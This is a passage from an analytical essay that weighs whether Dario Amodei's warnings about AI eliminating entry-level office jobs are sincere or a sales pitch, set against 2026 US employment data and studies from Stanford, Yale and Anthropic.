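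He was also careless with the forecast itself. In May 2025 he said that AI "could" eliminate the jobs, but in a footnote to the essay he wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of them. That sounds more certain, but it is a weaker claim because a job can be disrupted without being eliminated. He also repeated the range of one to five years without subtracting the eight months that had passed. If the period restarted in January 2026, it would end in January 2031 instead of May 2030. This vagueness might suit an advertiser, but it is also common among people who are sincerely guessing.

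### An unwelcome message for investors

Weinberg's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* reports that Amodei's leadership style frustrates some of Anthropic's investors. 凤凰网's translation describes a closed meeting with investors and advisers early in 2026, when public opinion of AI was very poor. A director proposed an image campaign about benefits such as drug discovery, like those Microsoft and Facebook ran at their height. Amodei immediately refused and said that this time the stakes were closer to humanity's survival.

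This is some of the best evidence for his sincerity, because he was defending a gloomy message in private to people who wanted a brighter one. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that he alarms investors to please them. But Anthropic later ran an advertisement during the 2026 World Cup that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones, while a narrator urged people to ask hard questions about AI. Anthropic paid to broadcast this, so it presumably thinks that seriousness is good for its reputation.

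According to the same account, Amodei had Anthropic's economists build mathematical models of how a "singularity", a point at which AI progress accelerates uncontrollably, would affect American output and unemployment. He could have wanted the results for publicity, but they would also be useful to him if he expected a singularity.

### The briefing with Jamie Dimon

On 5 May 2026 Amodei sat beside Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York. If his job-loss warnings are meant to sell Claude to companies like Dimon's, this is where one would expect him to make them.

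Instead, Lichtenberg reported, Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox. The 19th-century British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that total coal consumption rose when steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. Amodei applied the idea to labour, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them ten times as productive.

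If AI takes over nine of the ten hours a lawyer spends on each case, she can handle ten cases in the time one used to take. Whether lawyers keep their jobs then depends on how many more cases clients bring once the price falls. If the number of cases rises tenfold, the firm needs as many lawyers as before. If it only triples, the firm needs 30% (3 × 0.1) of the hours it used to pay for. The growth needed to preserve the jobs rises steeply as AI improves. At 99% automation the firm needs a hundred times as many cases, and at 100% it needs no lawyers, however many cases it has.

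The example also doesn't specify who does the remaining 10%. Lichtenberg pointed out that law firm partners may prosper while first-year associates lose the document review they used to do. Amodei's 2025 warning was about entry-level workers, so he could believe both that demand for legal work will grow and that juniors will suffer.

But Amodei also cautioned that AI is "moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that straining a system more than usual can produce "weird behaviors and this big disruption". The Jevons effect takes time, because customers have to find new uses for cheaper services and workers have to learn new tasks. If AI goes from doing 90% of a lawyer's job to doing 99% before demand has grown enough to make up for the first 90%, the lawyers lose their jobs anyway.

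The briefing may count against the sales-pitch charge, because Amodei left out the alarm where a seller would want it. Alternatively, he may have fitted his message to the audience. The head of a bank may be glad to save on salaries but not want to share a stage with someone predicting a bloodbath, so reassurance may sell better than alarm. That explanation is plausible, but a critic who adopts it has changed the accusation. If both alarming and reassuring remarks count as sales talk, nothing Amodei says could count against the charge.

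The occasion is an imperfect test. Lichtenberg called it a briefing to the press, so Amodei was addressing reporters as well as Dimon, and Anthropic's salespeople may tell a bank something different in private. Amodei also openly said that some companies would use AI to save money, which "leads to things like layoffs". He and Dimon both supported government-funded retraining and help for workers whose pay falls.

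### Did he change his mind in May?

Lichtenberg offered two explanations for the softer tone. Either Amodei had updated his view on new evidence, or talk of a bloodbath had become politically damaging while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. Lichtenberg assumed in both that Amodei's position had changed, but Amodei had changed his emphasis more than his beliefs. He had published the optimistic argument in 2024 and explained it again in January before arguing that it would probably not hold. In the remarks Lichtenberg quoted, Amodei presented that argument at length and kept only one of his four objections to it, the speed of AI.

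The date of another interview supports this. According to a photo caption in Lichtenberg's July article, Amodei spoke to Emily Chang at Anthropic's headquarters on 30 April, five days before the briefing. In that interview, which Bloomberg Originals did not release until 10 June, he said that his concern about jobs was unchanged and rejected the accusation of cheap marketing. If he made those remarks on 30 April, new evidence would have had to change his mind in less than a week. The Pentagon dispute had begun in February, so the political pressure was much the same on both days, although he may have felt it more beside a banker at the briefing than with a documentary crew.

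The order of publication also made Amodei look more changeable than he was. Lichtenberg described him as moderating in May and escalating again in June, but Amodei had made one of the two strong statements published in June in April. The other was a new essay.

### The June essay and afterwards

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts. He said this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. In a footnote he wrote that the pace of AI might overwhelm the Jevons paradox, as he had also said when he appeared with Dimon. He denied wanting to be a "prophet of doom" and rejected the industry's view that AI needed "better marketing", arguing that people were worried because the risks were real.

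The timing was inconvenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and had confidentially filed its S-1 on 1 June, as Fortune (2026) reported. Investors might still have welcomed the claim that AI can replace human thinking in general, but they had less reason to like the proposals Amodei attached to it. These included income support, which governments could fund with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and wage insurance, which pays workers the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. He also proposed tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, which would make replacing staff with Claude slightly less attractive.

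Anthropic's companion plan, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recommends government responses for unemployment at roughly 5%, at 10% and at an unprecedented level. Amodei wrote that Anthropic intended to put substantial money behind its proposals. That goes further than suggesting a token tax in an interview. However, Anthropic's jobs plan was a framework, and its legislative proposal was about testing AI models.

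Amodei's claim about how Anthropic steers customers away from cutting staff became stronger between his two 2026 essays. In January he wrote that AI companies might have "some room" to do this, that any competitive company would have to serve customers who wanted cuts as well as those who didn't, and that Anthropic was "actively thinking about this". By June he was writing that Anthropic "always does as much as it can" to help customers do more with their existing workforce. The company may have changed its practice in those five months. But "always" is hard to reconcile with January's more tentative account, and the later version is the one that answers the sales-pitch charge.

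In his video for investors before the November share sale, Amodei returned to the hopeful emphasis that Dimon had heard in May.

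## Evidence from employment data

Employment figures can show whether Amodei's forecast is coming true, but they are poor evidence of why he made it. His range of one to five years runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Unemployment had not jumped by May 2026, which rules out the fastest version of the forecast. Slower versions could still come true, because Amodei never said how quickly the losses would build up.

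### What the forecast would require

Amodei sketched a scenario for Axios with 10% growth and 20% unemployment. For that to happen in one year, output per worker would have to rise by about 32%. Aaron Sojourner cited a figure of 2–3% to CNN for the computer era. If he meant 2–3% a year, a 32% rise would take nine to fourteen years at that rate.

Amodei spoke of 10% growth every year, which would require larger productivity gains. Over five years, output would grow by 61%, and each remaining worker would have to produce 1.93 times as much as before, a gain of about 14% a year. Productivity actually grew 2.0% a year from early 2022 to early 2026, up from 1.6% before the pandemic, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026).

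Unemployment could reach 10%, the lower end of his range, without extraordinary growth. If the economy grew 2.5% a year until May 2030 and the labour force stayed the same size, a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would require output per worker to grow about 4.4% a year. That is a little over twice the recent rate, so this version of the forecast is ambitious but much less strange than the one Sojourner assessed.

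The 2025 warning's upper figure of 20% unemployment is also hard to reconcile with the loss of half of entry-level office jobs. For those losses alone to raise unemployment from 4% to 10%, entry-level office jobs would have to make up 12% of the labour force. For a rise to 20%, they would have to make up 32%. Unemployment of 20% would therefore almost certainly require heavy job losses among experienced workers or outside offices too.

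### Unemployment and hiring in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, about the same as when Amodei spoke to Axios. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, puts the number of unemployed people at 6.9 million. With today's labour force, a 10% rate would mean about 17 million. To reach that number by May 2030, the US would have to add roughly 250,000 unemployed people a month.

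Hiring looks weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The Labor Department also lowered its earlier job counts for September and October by 78,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Economists called the report confusing because the unemployment rate fell even as jobs disappeared (Global News, *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike*, 2026). The job count comes from a survey of employers, while the unemployment rate comes from a survey of households and leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

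Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI boom hits its 'final stages' as Anthropic goes public* that employers added an average of 48,000 jobs a month in the year to September, while the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter. Growth with few new jobs is what one would expect if AI were doing more of the work. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculated that recent growth should have added about 155,000 jobs a month, but he mainly blames the gap on a shortage of workers after a sharp change in immigration policy. When fewer people arrive, the economy also needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Morgan Stanley estimates that it needs about 50,000 a month, and two Federal Reserve economists think the number could be close to zero.

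National totals cannot separate AI from immigration, so economists compare workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it cannot.

### Anthropic's own comparison

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, and his colleague Maxim Massenkoff made such a comparison in a paper that Anthropic published in March 2026. They first measured each occupation's AI exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that AI can do or that people already use it for. From a standard list of the tasks in about 800 occupations, they kept those that a language model could in theory make twice as fast, then checked which of those tasks people were using Claude for at work. A task counted fully if Claude was automating it, but only half if Claude was helping a person do it. Computer programmers had the highest exposure, at 75% of their tasks. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had no exposure.

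Massenkoff and McCrory then used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and among those with no exposure. The gap had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They estimated that their method would detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's rate relative to the other group's. If everyone in the most exposed tenth lost their jobs, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would rise from 3% to 43%, and the national rate from 4% to 13%. That national rate is within Amodei's range, so a disruption of the kind he described should be visible in the survey long before it is complete.

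McCrory updated the analysis in July 2026 and again found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory wrote that he did not think AI would raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. McCrory explained that Claude's abilities are uneven, that it does not handle every task of any occupation on the list, and that complex work still needs people to direct Claude and catch its errors.

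McCrory's prediction covers only the year to July 2027, and Amodei's period runs for almost three years after that. McCrory also accepted that the outlook would change if AI began to automate innovation itself. He and Amodei disagree about the likely pace, but a stable job market in 2027 followed by heavy job losses in 2029 would be consistent with what both have said.

The March paper did report one sign of weaker hiring. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in highly exposed occupations averaged 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Older workers showed no such fall. The young people who missed out on these jobs may have stayed in jobs they already had, found other work or gone back to school rather than become unemployed. A comparison of unemployment by occupation would also have missed those who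 had never worked, because they had no previous occupation to report.

### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence on young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford University study of payroll records from the company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Its August 2026 update, with data to June 2026, found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

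The 19% is a relative figure and does not necessarily mean that AI eliminated 19% of these jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones, which leaves a gap of 19% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than because they dismissed more.

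A year earlier the gap was 15%. If it kept widening by about four points a year, it would be around 35% in May 2030 and would not reach 50% until 2034. The comparison is rough, because Amodei was talking about entry-level office jobs rather than an age group, and he expected the losses to accelerate. It does suggest that the decline would have to speed up for his forecast to come true.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they give several reasons for doubt. More and less exposed occupations had already diverged in some ways before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so if employers wanted fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, employment in these jobs would fall most. The gap is also smaller in national surveys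 than in ADP's records, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations.

They have partial answers. Exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a return to normal. They also suggest that AI may be replacing the written-down knowledge that degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education would hide part of AI's effect. Another possible cause is the rise in interest rates, which made companies more cautious about hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, argued that higher rates do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

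The most persuasive evidence in "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to automate work, and was flat or rising where they use it to augment their work. An explanation based on interest rates or remote work would not predict that difference.

SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar trouble for young workers in the US and the UK, starting in 2022. That date casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because ChatGPT only came out at the end of November that year. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, looked at what new graduates had studied rather than the jobs they held. In the subjects most exposed to AI, the share who had a job soon after graduating fell by 5 percentage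 points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

Employers describe the same pattern. In 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic's economists heard about few layoffs but less hiring (*Working with AI*, 2026). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior technical positions had become a smaller share of the company's own hiring. By August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Anthropic and the companies interviewed are unusually keen users of AI, so they may show where other companies are heading or may be unrepresentative. The pattern matches the first step in the sequence Axios described in 2025, in which employers stop opening new positions before they replace anyone.

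### Why the studies disagree

The Budget Lab at Yale University, a policy research centre, has been the main source of reassuring results. Its *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) examined how the share of workers in each kind of job changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Widespread automation should leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk, as one of the researchers explained for Brookings. The paper found that the mix of jobs was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was common at work. It also found no relation between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment.

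Later updates had similar results. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* described a pattern like the spread of computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, though somewhat sharper in the first months. The analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

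Most of the disagreement with Stanford comes from which workers each team studied. Young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force. If they made up 3% of it, a shortfall of 19% would lower total employment by less than 0.6%, which is easy to miss in a study of the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find stability overall, so the two teams agree about the total but disagree about whether one group is doing badly. ADP's millions of records make it possible to study that group closely. Household surveys represent the country better, but they reach too few young workers in each occupation to give precise results.

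*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, is harder to reconcile with the Stanford findings. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found slower wage growth where people used Claude more, but no harm to employment. At Stanford, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer young workers employed and little change in base pay. Comparing whole occupations would hide a fall in junior hiring if companies kept or added experienced staff, which may explain the different employment results but not the different wage results.

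On the evidence so far, AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start office careers, but it has not caused mass unemployment. If AI is the cause, Amodei was right about which workers would be affected first. No evidence yet supports job losses on the scale he predicted.

### What Anthropic's research implies about motive

Anthropic has published a lot of research that undercuts its chief executive's timetable, which would be odd if the company were running a coordinated campaign of alarm about jobs. In January 2026, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* contrasted the company's findings with his warning. McCrory's July essay appeared a month after Amodei wrote of "a decent possibility" of lasting job loss. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030, unemployment stays within its historical range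 even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth. Job prospects for office workers worsen only in scenarios with faster growth than any in economic history.

Amodei knows this research well. He co-authored the 2025 paper behind the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's regular study of how people use Claude, and Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) thank him in the acknowledgements of *The Anthropic Economic Index Report*. He could presumably have discouraged his economists from contradicting him, but he hasn't. This is moderately good evidence that he isn't using the company to frighten people, though it doesn't show what he hopes to gain from his own interviews.

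A critic could answer that research showing little unemployment also helps sales, because a company that wants to buy Claude without alarming its staff can point to it. Anthropic's website lists *Working with AI* under both "Claude for Enterprise" and "Labor market". Anthropic's June 2026 report on the Index also includes survey results that a salesperson could quote. Of about 9,700 Claude users surveyed, 86% said AI made them work faster, and those who handed over the most work to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

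In the same survey, more than a third of respondents saw a greater than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year. Claude users who answer surveys are not typical workers, and their fears are not evidence of actual job losses. But Anthropic chose to publish these results, and a salesperson trying to reassure people would have left them out.

McCrory's essay came out when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had reason to want less alarm about jobs. But he and Massenkoff had reached the same conclusion in March, before the company filed for the sale.

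### Automation and augmentation

Amodei's 2025 warning was based on his expectation that companies would move from augmentation to automation. The Economic Index also tracks this split, and it showed no move towards automation between November 2025 and February 2026 on Claude.ai, the version that people use directly. Augmentation made up 53% of conversations there in February, the latest overall figure. It had been 52% in November, according to PPC Land.

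The API, through which businesses build Claude into their own software, matters more to the sales-pitch charge than Claude.ai does. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses through the API were automation. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) noted that the share had fallen sharply by February 2026, again the opposite of what Amodei expected. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how Anthropic's system classified the work, so the fall may not mean that businesses were keeping more people involved.

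Neither category measures jobs. Anthropic counts a request to translate a document as automation, even if the user would never have paid a translator. Augmentation can eliminate jobs too, if it lets three analysts do the work of four and their employer has no additional work. Buyers who take comfort from the 53% are therefore reading too much into it, as are critics who treat the 77% as a count of replaced workers.

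The split on Claude.ai also leaves out people who have moved to other products. In its June report, Anthropic compared how people write blog posts and articles with Claude in ordinary chats and in Claude Code, where Claude works as an agent. The typical chat user went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the typical Claude Code user gave one instruction and left Claude to do the rest.
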